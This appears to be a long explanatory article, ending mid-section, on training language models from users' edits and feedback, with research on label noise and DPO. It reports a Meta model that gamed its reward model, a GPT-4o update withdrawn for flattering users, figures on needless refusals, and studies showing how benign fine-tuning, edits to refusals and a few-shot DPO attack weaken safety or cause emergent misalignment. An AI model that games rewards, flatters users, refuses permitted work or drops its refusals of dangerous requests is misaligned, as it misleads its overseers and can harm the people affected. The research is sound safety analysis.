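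On April 24, 2026, GitHub extended its training data to include data from users on its Free, Pro and Pro+ plans, unless they opt out. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) is unusually direct about edits because it lists outputs "modified by you," but it doesn't explain how the company would use them. GitHub had already trained on data from Microsoft employees and reports higher acceptance rates in several programming languages, without giving figures.

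### Paid annotators and translators

Meta trained its Llama 3 models partly on edited replies. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes annotators comparing replies from two models and rating how much better the preferred one was. They could then edit that reply themselves or tell the model how to improve it. This gave some prompts three ranked replies, with the edited one first, the originally preferred one second and the rejected one last. Meta doesn't say how many prompts had all three, or how the edited replies affected the models.

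Meta used its preference data for reward models and DPO. It added an SFT term to the DPO loss, with a weight of 0.2, partly to stop the preferred replies from becoming less likely. The early ensemble in Misra and colleagues' experiment also combined SFT with DPO.

Meta continued to use rewrites in the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 versions of these models, which started from Llama 3.1. Annotators rewrote weak replies according to written guidelines. In one task, they deliberately challenged a character and wrote a better reply if both of the model's replies broke the character's instructions. The share of replies that broke instructions fell from 26.6 percent in the second version to 5.8 percent in the eighth. Nie and colleagues credit the annotation process, though a lot else changed between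 those versions.

They also tried to learn from ordinary users, using emoji reactions, written feedback and whether the user kept chatting. They do not list users' own rewrites among these signals. The signals were noisy even after heavy filtering. The team ultimately used only two, continued chatting and thumbs-up, and only to help choose training examples. Annotators' preferences remained the main reward.

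Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, a measure of how many people used the characters and how much. Version 12 was the exception. Its replies scored higher than the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time on a reward model trained on user conversations, but only 43.7 percent of the time on one trained on internal conversations. Among people who used the characters, use fell by 2.9 percent. The model had learned to score well on one reward model rather than to write replies users liked, and it had also started to overuse emoji. Meta now treats a win rate above 65 percent as a warning.

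Nvidia's experience shows how much supervision paid editing can need. For *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the company had three to five people comment on each reply and a separate group edit it to address the comments. Early on, editors often ignored the comments and changed whatever they thought needed changing. Among 3,274 replies that had both a bad edit of this kind and a corrected one, the bad edits shortened the reply by 122 characters on average, while the corrected ones lengthened it by about 33. The researchers suspect that editors preferred deleting because it is less work than writing.

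The researchers collected edits of 14,461 replies and used them to train a model that revises another model's drafts. After supervised fine-tuning, this model often returned the draft unchanged. Human editors had kept most of the wording, especially near the beginning, so copying was correct for most tokens, and supervised fine-tuning weights every token equally. The researchers then trained the model on preferences that ranked a good edit above an unchanged draft.

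Machine translation used this kind of data well before chatbots did. Professional translators often correct a machine's draft, which is called post-editing and produces an edit triple of source sentence, draft and correction. Researchers have long used the amount of correction to measure translation quality. Developers can train a translation system on the corrected sentences or train a second system to make similar corrections. The source sentence also gives the translator a fixed meaning to preserve, whereas Sam was free to add "Friday." But the system may still be very unlikely to produce the translator's wording. CH-Wang and colleagues point to one answer from translation research, which is to train the system on its own output after steering that output toward the human version.

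### Chatbot providers' terms

OpenAI says ChatGPT undergoes "further training on the conversations people have with it" unless the user opts out. OpenAI saves users' edits with the conversation, so this wording could cover them, but it leaves unclear whether the company trains on the original reply, the edited one, both or neither. The opt-out applies to new conversations, so it may not exclude edits a user made before opting out.

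Anthropic changed its consumer terms in 2025 to allow training on chats if the user leaves the training setting on. As with OpenAI, we can tell little from this permission about which parts of a chat become training examples. OpenAI has been more open about users' votes on replies, acknowledging that it used them as a reward in the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025 for flattering users.

### What the reported gains measure

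Most of these companies test new models on real users, and several use proper control groups. This makes their figures more convincing than results from simulated editors on whether people accept or keep a reply. But the control group usually gets the previous model, and a new release can differ from it in data, prompts, speed and training method all at once.

Meta tested some parts of its training separately. For example, training on prompts from conversations with the latest model increased the amount of use by 10.6 percent compared with training on prompts from older versions. Meta reports no such test for annotators' rewrites. To measure the effect of edits, a company would need to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training data includes edits.

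The figures are also weak evidence of safety, because users can accept and keep code without noticing a security hole in it. GitHub expects data from the public to make Copilot's suggestions more secure, but the benefit it reports from employees' data is a higher acceptance rate. GitHub's posts on training Copilot and Cursor's posts on Tab and Composer don't report how often the code people kept was insecure.

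Meta ran automated safety checks on its character models and had testers try to make them misbehave. It also tracked needless refusals, which fell from more than 20 percent of replies to under 5 percent in tests on users' prompts. That is an improvement if the model still refuses when it should, but the main measures Meta tracked across versions don't include how often the model gave harmful replies. Cursor's five-hour cycle leaves people even less time to look for such changes before a release.

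## How reliable is an edit as a sign of a better answer?

An edit shows that one person wanted different words on one occasion. A developer who trains a shared model on it assumes two further things: that the edited reply is better than the original, and that it would also be better for other people who send the same prompt. Sam's email shows several ways these assumptions can fail:

- Sam might cut the apology but miss the made-up time, so the edited reply is still wrong.
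- Sam might like "Hi" when most people writing to a manager would rather have "Dear."
- Sam might misremember the schedule and change a correct time to a wrong one.
- Sam might address Priya as "Your Majesty" because of a running joke, or make the email rude because it belongs to a character in a short story.
- Sam might add "Friday," which suits this meeting and no other.

The edit triple has the same form in every case. DPO can handle the half-finished fix, but in the other cases the edited reply, which the pair marks as better, can be worse for everyone except Sam.

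### What people change

Health care offers some of the best evidence on real edits, because clinicians review AI drafts as part of their work and hospital systems can store both versions. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts that software had written from recordings of appointments with the final versions, using 200 notes by 73 clinicians at a California medical center. The researchers sorted the changes into 713 units of one or more sentences, each of which could contain several kinds of change.

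Most of the changes concerned medical facts. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40 percent of the units, symptoms in 30 percent, medications in 27 percent and diagnoses in 26 percent. Only 7 percent involved tone or how certain the note sounded. One clinician replaced "Keppra one pump BID," a garbled prescription for an epilepsy drug, with "Keppra 500 mg BID."

This is good evidence for learning from edits. A clinician has a stake in the note being right, and the correction shows which words were wrong and what should replace them. Human review also reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care.

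But a factual edit isn't always useful for training. Jeong and colleagues found that clinicians also add facts that the software had no way to know. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* describes clinicians editing for reasons besides accuracy, such as satisfying billing rules, protecting themselves legally or following the habits of their specialty. A model could usefully learn some of these conventions, but only for the clinics where they apply.

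A single edit can have several motives, as an example from a Dutch hospital shows. A patient who had recently had norovirus asked about a stool test. The AI draft advised waiting until three weeks after the symptoms. The clinician's reply, reproduced in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, advised waiting four weeks, named the specific test the patient was due to have, explained what would happen if the result was high, and added "Get well soon!" The change from three weeks to four might correct a general mistake or apply only to that test, and we can't tell which from the patient's message, the draft and the edited reply alone.

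Outside medicine, edits probably depend more on taste. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited AI-generated text to match their own writing style. Some removed words and punctuation that people associate with AI, such as "dive" and em dashes. Others changed "cozy" to "comfortable" or "assistance" to "help." These changes show that a careful edit can still be useless to other people, although the study can't show how common such edits are in ordinary use, because the task asked for personal style.

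### Replies that nobody edits

People leave replies unedited for many reasons, so even if an edit means that something was wrong, the lack of one doesn't mean that the reply was fine. The theory of Misra and colleagues treats an unedited reply as fine by giving an empty edit a cost of zero.

Users may not notice an error in a reply. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. The radiologists were rating images rather than editing drafts, and the researchers had planted an unusually large number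 of errors. Still, if experts go along with wrong answers this often, a user's acceptance of a draft is weak evidence that the draft was correct. Omissions are probably even harder to catch, because the reader has to think of something that isn't on the page.

People may also ignore the draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York whose software drafted an answer to every patient message. They used 19.4 percent of the drafts, and 80 percent of the messages got no reply. A system that recorded "no edit" for those messages would count thousands of unused drafts as perfect.

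Very bad drafts can also be missing from the data. In the Dutch hospital, clinicians started from a blank page for 42 percent of 919 messages. Even when they started from the draft, most kept no more than a tenth of its text. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that fixing a draft may take a physician longer than writing the reply, which gives physicians a good reason to discard bad drafts. The log of edits would then contain mostly drafts that were worth fixing.

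The amount of editing also depends on the person. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9 percent of the words in 960 notes and left 14.9 percent of the notes untouched. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent. Specialty explains some of this range, since ear, nose and throat doctors changed about four times as much as family doctors. A developer who penalizes a model for the amount of editing its drafts need has to compare drafts for similar users and tasks, or the model may learn only which users edit heavily.

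The same caution applies to words that users leave unchanged. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* covers a trial by Tai-Seale and colleagues in which physicians changed the substance of AI replies to patients but kept the pleasantries, although some complained that the tone was too nice. SFT on these edited replies would train the model to produce more of those pleasantries.

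### Random mistakes

The simplest mathematical model of label noise assumes that every preference pair has the same chance ε, called the flip rate, of marking the worse reply as better. If ε is 0.2, one pair in five is mislabeled, whatever the topic.

Random label flips weaken a preference without reversing it. If everyone truly prefers one reply and a fifth of the labels flip, the labels still favor that reply by four to one. Ordinary DPO would learn to favor it too, but too weakly.

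Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, worked out a correction. Let L(y', y) be the DPO loss when the log marks y' as better, and L(y, y') the loss for the same pair with the labels swapped. The corrected loss is:

$$\hat L_\varepsilon=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y',y)-\varepsilon\,L(y,y')}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.2, this becomes 1.33 times the loss for the recorded order minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite order. The subtraction offsets the effect of flipped pairs elsewhere in the data.

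The earlier DPO example, where a margin of 1 gave a loss of 0.313, can serve as a check on the correction. Swapping the labels changes the margin to −1 and the loss to 1.313. If a fifth of such pairs have swapped labels, ordinary DPO's average loss is 0.8 × 0.313 + 0.2 × 1.313 = 0.513, which is higher than it would be with clean data. The corrected loss is −0.020 for a correctly labeled pair and 1.647 for a swapped one. Their average is 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313, the same as with clean data.

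The correction is right only on average and doesn't identify which pairs are wrong, so it needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO needs with clean labels. For a flip rate ε of 0.2, that is 2.8 times as much, and for 0.4 it is 25 times. At 0.5 the labels are random, so no amount of data would help.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method by training a small model, GPT-2 Large, to write positive movie reviews, which they scored with a separate sentiment model. DPO with clean data scored 0.99. After they flipped 40 percent of the labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and the corrected version scored 0.99. The task was easy and had a known answer. The researchers also knew the flip rate because they had set it, but a company with real edits would have to estimate it.

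Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, put the usual share of wrong labels in real preference datasets at 20 to 40 percent. Their loss function, UDPO, needs only an upper limit, below one half, on the share of flipped labels. Ordinary DPO gives the most weight to pairs that contradict what the model has learned, but UDPO gives them very little because they are often mislabeled.

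The experiment compared several methods on conversations in which people had chosen the more helpful of two replies. The table shows how often GPT-5 preferred the trained Llama 3.2 3B model's replies to those of the same model before preference training. The flips are in addition to any mistakes already in the data.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
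| Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' correction | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% |
| UDPO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |

Even without a correction, models can tolerate a fair amount of random noise in their training data. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on human ratings and found that they remained competitive on two benchmarks when 25 percent of the labels were randomly corrupted. Scores on safety questions held up especially well, perhaps because one of the two replies is often obviously worse. If mistakes in edits were random, a company with plenty of data could probably tolerate them.

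### Mistakes that point the same way

Errors in edits are unlikely to be random, because people who want the same thing make the same change. Suppose a company collects 10,000 edits, of which 300 concern dangerous requests. In 240 of those, the user replaced a refusal with compliance, and in the other 60, the user replaced a harmful answer with a refusal. The remaining 9,700 edits are all improvements.

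By the company's standards, only 2.4 percent of the edits are wrong, or 240 of 10,000. But all 240 are among the 300 edits that compare refusing a dangerous request with complying, so 80 percent of those 300 favor compliance. The other 9,700 edits are good, but they give the model little direct guidance about whether to refuse or comply. If the 240 mistakes had been spread randomly across the dataset, only about 7 would have been among the 300, and the other 293 would have easily outnumbered them.

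The correction for random flips makes this slightly worse. When a share q of the pairs favors one kind of answer, the corrected loss behaves as if the share were:

$$\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With q = 0.8 and the dataset's overall error rate of ε = 0.024, the result is 0.815, so the correction slightly strengthens the case for compliance. If a cautious company assumed a higher error rate, such as 0.2, the result would be exactly 1, as if all 300 users had wanted the model to comply. The formula treats the majority as right and the 60 edits in favor of refusing as random mistakes.

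Collecting more edits doesn't help either. Ten times as many would give 2,400 against 600, and the model would learn the wrong preference with more confidence.

Some newer methods allow the flip rate to depend on the content. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair, and *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests a method on flips that depend on reply length. Wang and colleagues extend their theory to rates that vary from prompt to prompt. Varying rates are much closer to how edits go wrong, but the theory still requires every rate to be below one half, and the rate for dangerous requests in the example is 0.8.

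If the company knew that rate, it could reverse the labels on those 300 pairs and treat the remaining 20 percent as noise. But it can't learn the rate from the edits, because a log in which 80 percent of people correctly prefer compliance looks identical to one in which 80 percent of the labels are wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* attributes flips to things that interfere with a person's real preference, such as distraction or tampering. The 240 users in the example, however, may have recorded their preferences accurately. Their edits are wrong only by a standard from outside the data, such as the company's safety policy.

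Paid annotators also have consistent biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined a dataset used to train several reward models and found that when only one of two replies had a structured format, people chose it 65.5 percent of the time. The models often relied on such features more than people did, so training can strengthen a mild preference that annotators share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress could also bias the data if annotators work under the same bad conditions, since averaging doesn't remove a shift that many of them share. They propose tests for this but have not yet run them.

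### Learning from users' follow-up messages

Real users' edits are mostly private, but large collections of chatbot conversations are public. Researchers have used these conversations to study a related signal, the user's next message.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had GPT-4o mini write replacements for replies that had drawn complaints. It wrote one set from the original request alone and another from the request, the old reply and the complaint. The researchers then used SFT to train two small models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, on each set, using conversations from two sources.

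On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, training on the replies written with the complaint led to better scores in three of the four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users, it led to worse scores in all four. With conversations from one of the sources, Vicuna's WildBench score rose from 26.0 to 28.7 after training on replies written from scratch, but fell to 24.5 after training on replies written with the complaint. One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that WildBench requests are already clear, and a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. Training on edits could plausibly have the same effect. For example, a model that has seen many users shorten emails might shorten one for somebody who asked for detail.

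Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that automated judges cause such results to underrate feedback. They asked models to improve 1,000 replies from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. Including the complaint raised the share of cases in which the model fixed the problem from 70 to 89 percent for a larger model and from 26 to 53 percent for a smaller one. In cases where only the version written with the complaint fixed the problem, a strong AI judge that did not see the complaint preferred that version just 34 percent of the time for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller.

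This supports using edits, since it suggests that people notice problems that a model can't find by itself. In the test on real conversations, however, another AI model decided whether each problem had been fixed, and its decisions agreed only slightly with a human's (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In a second test, the researchers planted errors in good replies, so they knew what needed fixing. Agreement rose to 0.81, and the smaller model fixed 78 percent of the errors with feedback and 43 percent without it. The researchers did not train a model on the improved replies.

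They also had to discard much of the feedback first. A model classified only 47.9 percent of the complaints as ones that should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86 percent of the classifications in a sample. In a typical discarded case, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The share may differ for edits, but a company would need the same kind of filter before training a shared model on them.

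Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, let the model work out what each message implies. Their method shows the model the user's next message, o, and checks how this changes the probability of each token in the reply the user was responding to:

$$A_k=\log\frac{\pi(y_k\mid x,o,y_{<k})}{\pi(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

If the user writes "Rewrite in a formal, professional tone," the word "Hey" becomes less likely in hindsight. Its A value is then negative, and training lowers its probability in similar situations. If the user instead changes the subject and asks for 27 × 4, the A values stay close to zero and the model learns almost nothing. This handles one kind of noise, because the developer doesn't have to separate relevant messages from irrelevant ones.

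The researchers trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on 14,000 conversations selected because they contained feedback. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and its score on a set of hard math and coding prompts rose from 14.0 to 15.5. With 14,000 conversations picked at random, the AlpacaEval score still rose slightly, to 50.7, but the math and coding score fell to 13.4. So training on messy data with this method can work without much damage, though selecting the data helps. The main benchmarks cover helpfulness, following instructions, writing, math, coding and knowledge, but not whether a model refuses harmful requests.

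Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals," and that users could steer a model toward unsafe behavior over time. Ignoring irrelevant messages does not prevent this, because a demand to stop refusing is highly relevant to a refusal. The researchers suggest that developers might add principles to the prompt the model receives in hindsight, to guide how it interprets feedback.

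Liu and colleagues found signs of the problem in existing conversations. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than randomly chosen ones, and the researchers read examples in which users praised models for answering requests they should have refused. Refusals made up under 3 percent of replies and were about as common before praise as before complaints. Harmful feedback of this kind may therefore be a small part of the data, like the 240 edits in the constructed example, and would barely affect an average over all conversations.

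## Can ordinary users' edits weaken a model's refusals?

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but models also refuse some harmless ones that look dangerous. Suppose a nurse asks for the maximum safe dose of a common painkiller, the model declines, and the nurse replaces the refusal with the correct dose. Someone else asks for help with a crime, gets the same refusal and replaces it with an agreement to help. Both edit triples mark the refusal as the worse reply. A company has to look at the request and the new text to tell that only the nurse's edit is worth learning from.

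SFT trains the model to imitate the new text, which makes the refusal less likely because the probabilities of all possible replies to a prompt add up to 1. DPO also lowers the refusal's probability directly. Models tend to refuse very different requests in nearly the same words, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." Training that makes those words less likely after the nurse's question may also do so after a dangerous one, because the same weights produce both replies.

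People who could write out the answer to a dangerous request seldom need to ask for it, so full rewrites of refusals to such requests are probably rare. Changing only the first few words from a refusal to an agreement is much less work, and it still gives DPO a pair of replies in which agreeing is preferred to refusing.

### A worked example

The edit-cost formula gives an idea of how strong this pressure can be. With only two possible replies, the total Z(x) cancels and the formula becomes:

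$$\frac{\pi_\star(\text{comply})}{\pi_\star(\text{refuse})}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{comply})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{refuse})}\;e^{(c_{\text{refuse}}-c_{\text{comply}})/\beta}$$

If the reference model refuses a dangerous request 95 percent of the time, the odds of compliance start at 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. If users' edits carry an average penalty of 1.0 for the refusal and 0.1 for a compliant answer, and β is 0.2, those odds are multiplied by e^(0.9/0.2) = e^4.5, or 90, which brings them to 4.74. The best policy therefore complies 4.74/5.74 = 83 percent of the time.

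A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, but for every request, including those where users' edits are plainly useful. The table compares the dangerous request with the earlier choice between a stiff email and a short one.

| | Complies with the dangerous request | Writes the short email |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 5% | 10% |
| β = 1 | 11% | 17% |
| β = 0.5 | 24% | 27% |
| β = 0.2 | 83% | 69% |
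| β = 0.1 | 99.8% | 98% |

Raising β from 0.2 to 0.5 prevents most of the damage, along with most of the improvement in the emails.

A separate safety term is more selective because it adds a fixed penalty only for complying with dangerous requests. With a penalty of 0.9, complying and refusing score equally, and the compliance rate stays at 5 percent. With a penalty of 1.5, it falls to 0.3 percent. Neither penalty changes the emails. Recognizing dangerous requests is the hard part. If a classifier misses one in ten, the best policy complies with the missed requests 83 percent of the time, and overall compliance is about 8.5 percent, which is higher than before training.

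The refusal cost of 1.0 is an assumption, and the real figure could be much lower. Many users who get a refusal will close the window or rephrase the request instead of editing the reply, which makes the cost zero. If one user in five rewrites the refusal at a cost of 1.0 and the others leave it unedited, the average cost is 0.2 and the best policy complies only 8 percent of the time.

The average penalty for a refusal could also be higher if the developer divides the number of changed words by the length of the model's reply. Refusals are short, so replacing a 10-word refusal with a 300-word answer would give a penalty of 30, and the average would reach 1.0 even if only one user in 30 made such an edit. Capping the penalty for any single edit would prevent this.

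### Fine-tuning on harmful and harmless data

The formula treats each request separately, so it can't show whether editing replies to one kind of request affects refusals of another. Testing this takes an experiment, and no published study appears to have trained a model on real users' edits and then measured its refusals. Misra et al. and Jeong et al. trained on simulated edits and didn't measure refusals. The evidence on refusals comes from fine-tuning on other kinds of data.

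In an early and influential study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave two then-current models 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, before and after fine-tuning them. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies that got the most harmful rating before and after fine-tuning.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B Chat |
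|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The 100 harmful examples paired harmful requests with harmful answers. They resemble the worst edits in a log, without the thousands of style changes and corrections that would normally surround them. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of ordinary requests with helpful answers, and nobody designed them to weaken safety. Training on them did much less damage, but it still made harmful replies several times as common. (The starting rates vary because each dataset came with its own instructions to the model.)

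Newer models have the same weakness. Cao, Lyu and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open models, using five harmless datasets (*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, 2026). In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

The kind of data made a large difference. In the main set of runs, which used 1,600 examples each, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 of the 21, and a collection of programming requests in 15. The median increases in compliance were 22, 22 and 15 points, respectively. Math word problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect, although the math problems raised one model's compliance by 23 to 35 points.

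If this pattern holds for edits, edits from a general chatbot are riskier than edits from a specialized tool. A general chatbot's log, like Alpaca, covers many kinds of requests, and nearly all its replies are answers rather than refusals. Liu and colleagues studied two collections of public conversations and found that about 2.5 percent of replies were refusals in one and under 1 percent in the other. Training data made from edits to similar conversations would contain few refusals. However, a lightly edited reply is mostly the model's own wording, while the answers in Alpaca and Dolly came from elsewhere, so training on light edits may change the model less.

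Cao and colleagues also looked for what had changed inside the models. They trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, on the original models and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92 percent of harmful requests. At the last token before the model's answer, the separation between harmful and harmless requests fell to a median of 38 percent of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87 percent in the others.

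The fine-tuned models still contained the information that a request was harmful, but it was weaker at the point where the reply begins. This suggests that a repair should strengthen the link between that information and refusing, rather than reteach the models which requests are harmful. In a subset of the runs that ended with weakened refusals, compliance rose by 22 points in total, 9 of them within the first 200 examples, so keeping a training run short offers little protection.

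### Why the measurements disagree

Researchers can get very different results from the same model and nearly the same data. Cao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on math problems and found that it then complied with at most 1.4 percent of harmful requests. *RefusalGuard* (2026) trained the same model on the same collection of problems but reports a substantial loss of safety.

Results for Alpaca conflict in the opposite direction. Cao and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B complied with at least 34 percent of harmful requests after training on Alpaca. But in *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on 1,000 examples from a cleaned-up version of the dataset. Its average harm rating on one test was 1.13, on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help).

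Some of the measured loss of safety is due to training settings and chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared 150 fine-tuned checkpoints and found that the loss depended on the number of passes through the data and on how much randomness the model used when writing its replies. Cao and colleagues repeated each run with three random seeds, and compliance differed by up to 26 points between seeds.

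*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that harmless training changed compliance by different amounts depending on the model and the languages used in training and testing. A company that trains on edits from around the world would have to check refusals after every update, in other languages as well as English.

### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow set of bad answers can weaken a model's refusals and also make it behave badly on unrelated topics. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code that contained deliberate security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. As Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the rate was 20 percent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked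 because the answers were interesting, and 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to other subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other topics, with 6,000 examples in each set. Every set made the model broadly misaligned, and subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

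The researchers attribute this to the characters that a model learns to imitate from its general training text, some of whom are malicious or sarcastic. Such characters typically give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens the model's internal features for them, and these features then affect replies on every subject. The researchers identified several of these features. Artificially strengthening one made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. This is good evidence that the features help cause the behavior.

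Other models vary widely in susceptibility. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and only two became misaligned both times. Both were very large, with more than 200 billion weights. Stopping training early would have prevented misalignment in five of the seven affected runs while keeping at least 90 percent of what the model had learned about writing insecure code. Training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models, and stopping early could not prevent this without losing more of what they had learned, perhaps because the test questions also dealt with harm and safety.

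The link between model size and misalignment is uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship across eight models and thirteen datasets. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study that found rates well under 1 percent in open models.

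Low rates are also hard to interpret. *Position* (2026) trained a model on harmless statements of unusual aesthetic taste, and an AI judge classified 5.9 percent of the model's coherent answers as misaligned, compared with the 4 percent the paper quotes from another study for misaligned code. The paper concludes that harmless data can cause emergent misalignment, but the judge may have mistaken odd answers for malicious ones.

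Ordinary edits look very different from the data behind these results. Every answer in the original training set was bad in the same way, whereas most people edit a reply to make it more accurate or more to their taste. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad answers. Mild misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the health advice was bad, or 75 percent of the code. In the earlier example, 2.4 percent of the 10,000 logged edits were bad. Wang and colleagues warn that shares below 25 percent are not necessarily safe, because deliberately planted examples can change a model at much lower shares.

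The closest everyday equivalent to the insecure code is probably code that programmers accept without noticing its security flaws. The model often wrote those flaws itself, so training on them may reinforce an existing weakness more than it teaches a new one.

In a preliminary result from the OpenAI team, GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and gave some misaligned answers after only 5 to 10 training steps on ordinary text written by people. Users write part of every edited reply, so a developer should check for this effect even if the log of edits has no harmful content.

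### Correcting mistaken refusals

Some refusals are mistakes, and users' edits can help find them. When a model refuses a nurse who has a good reason to ask, the nurse's edit gives the developer both an example of the mistake and a better answer. Leaving such edits out of the training data would keep the model's refusals as they are, including the ones that protect nobody.

However, training only on corrections of this kind can be dangerous. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) used DPO to correct Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of safe requests. Mistaken refusals fell from 8.8 to 0.4 percent, but compliance with harmful requests rose from 11 to 87 percent.

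SFT on harmless replies can also weaken a model's refusals. *Safety Offset Learning* trained models to give harmless answers to harmless requests that they had tended to refuse. As these examples went from 10 to 100 percent of a 1,000-example training set, the trained model's average harm rating rose from 1.33 to 2.47 out of 5, with most of the increase above 70 percent. The share of harmful requests that got a reply without any refusal phrase rose from 11 to 94 percent. Harm ratings rose less steeply, so many of those replies were probably not very harmful.

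The small effect at 10 percent is somewhat reassuring about ordinary edit logs. Refusals are rare in public chat logs, so corrections of them should be a small part of an edit log unless people edit refusals much more often than other replies. A company trying to fix mistaken refusals quickly could easily lose this protection if it trained only on the edits that replaced a refusal, because its data would then look more like the 100 percent condition. The researchers used SFT, so their result doesn't show that 10 percent would be safe with DPO.

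How much an edit improves a refusal depends partly on where the line is drawn between refusing and complying. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) used separate AI judges for harmful and safe requests because one standard did not suit both. The judge for harmful requests counted a reply as compliant even if it offered only vague alternatives. Such a reply is still unhelpful when the request is safe, so the second judge had stricter criteria for compliance. A developer who uses one judge for both kinds of request could therefore miss a model that no longer says "I can't" to a nurse asking about a dose but still doesn't give it.

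Models can also give partial help instead of refusing or fully complying. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained o3 with refusals and the later GPT-5 Thinking with safe completions, which give as much help as possible without the dangerous details. OpenAI also trained two models that differed only in this part of their safety training.

Safe completions could reduce the pressure that edits put on a model to comply, because users have less to rewrite. Suppose the reference model in the worked example still complied fully 5 percent of the time, but gave a safe partial answer 45 percent of the time and refused the other 50 percent. If users' edits to the partial answer carried a penalty of 0.4 and everything else stayed the same, the best policy would comply fully 32 percent of the time, down from 83 percent, and give the partial answer 64 percent of the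 time. These penalties are made up, and 32 percent is still far too high for a dangerous request, but the example shows how a useful alternative can remove much of the pressure to comply fully.

### Mixing in safety examples

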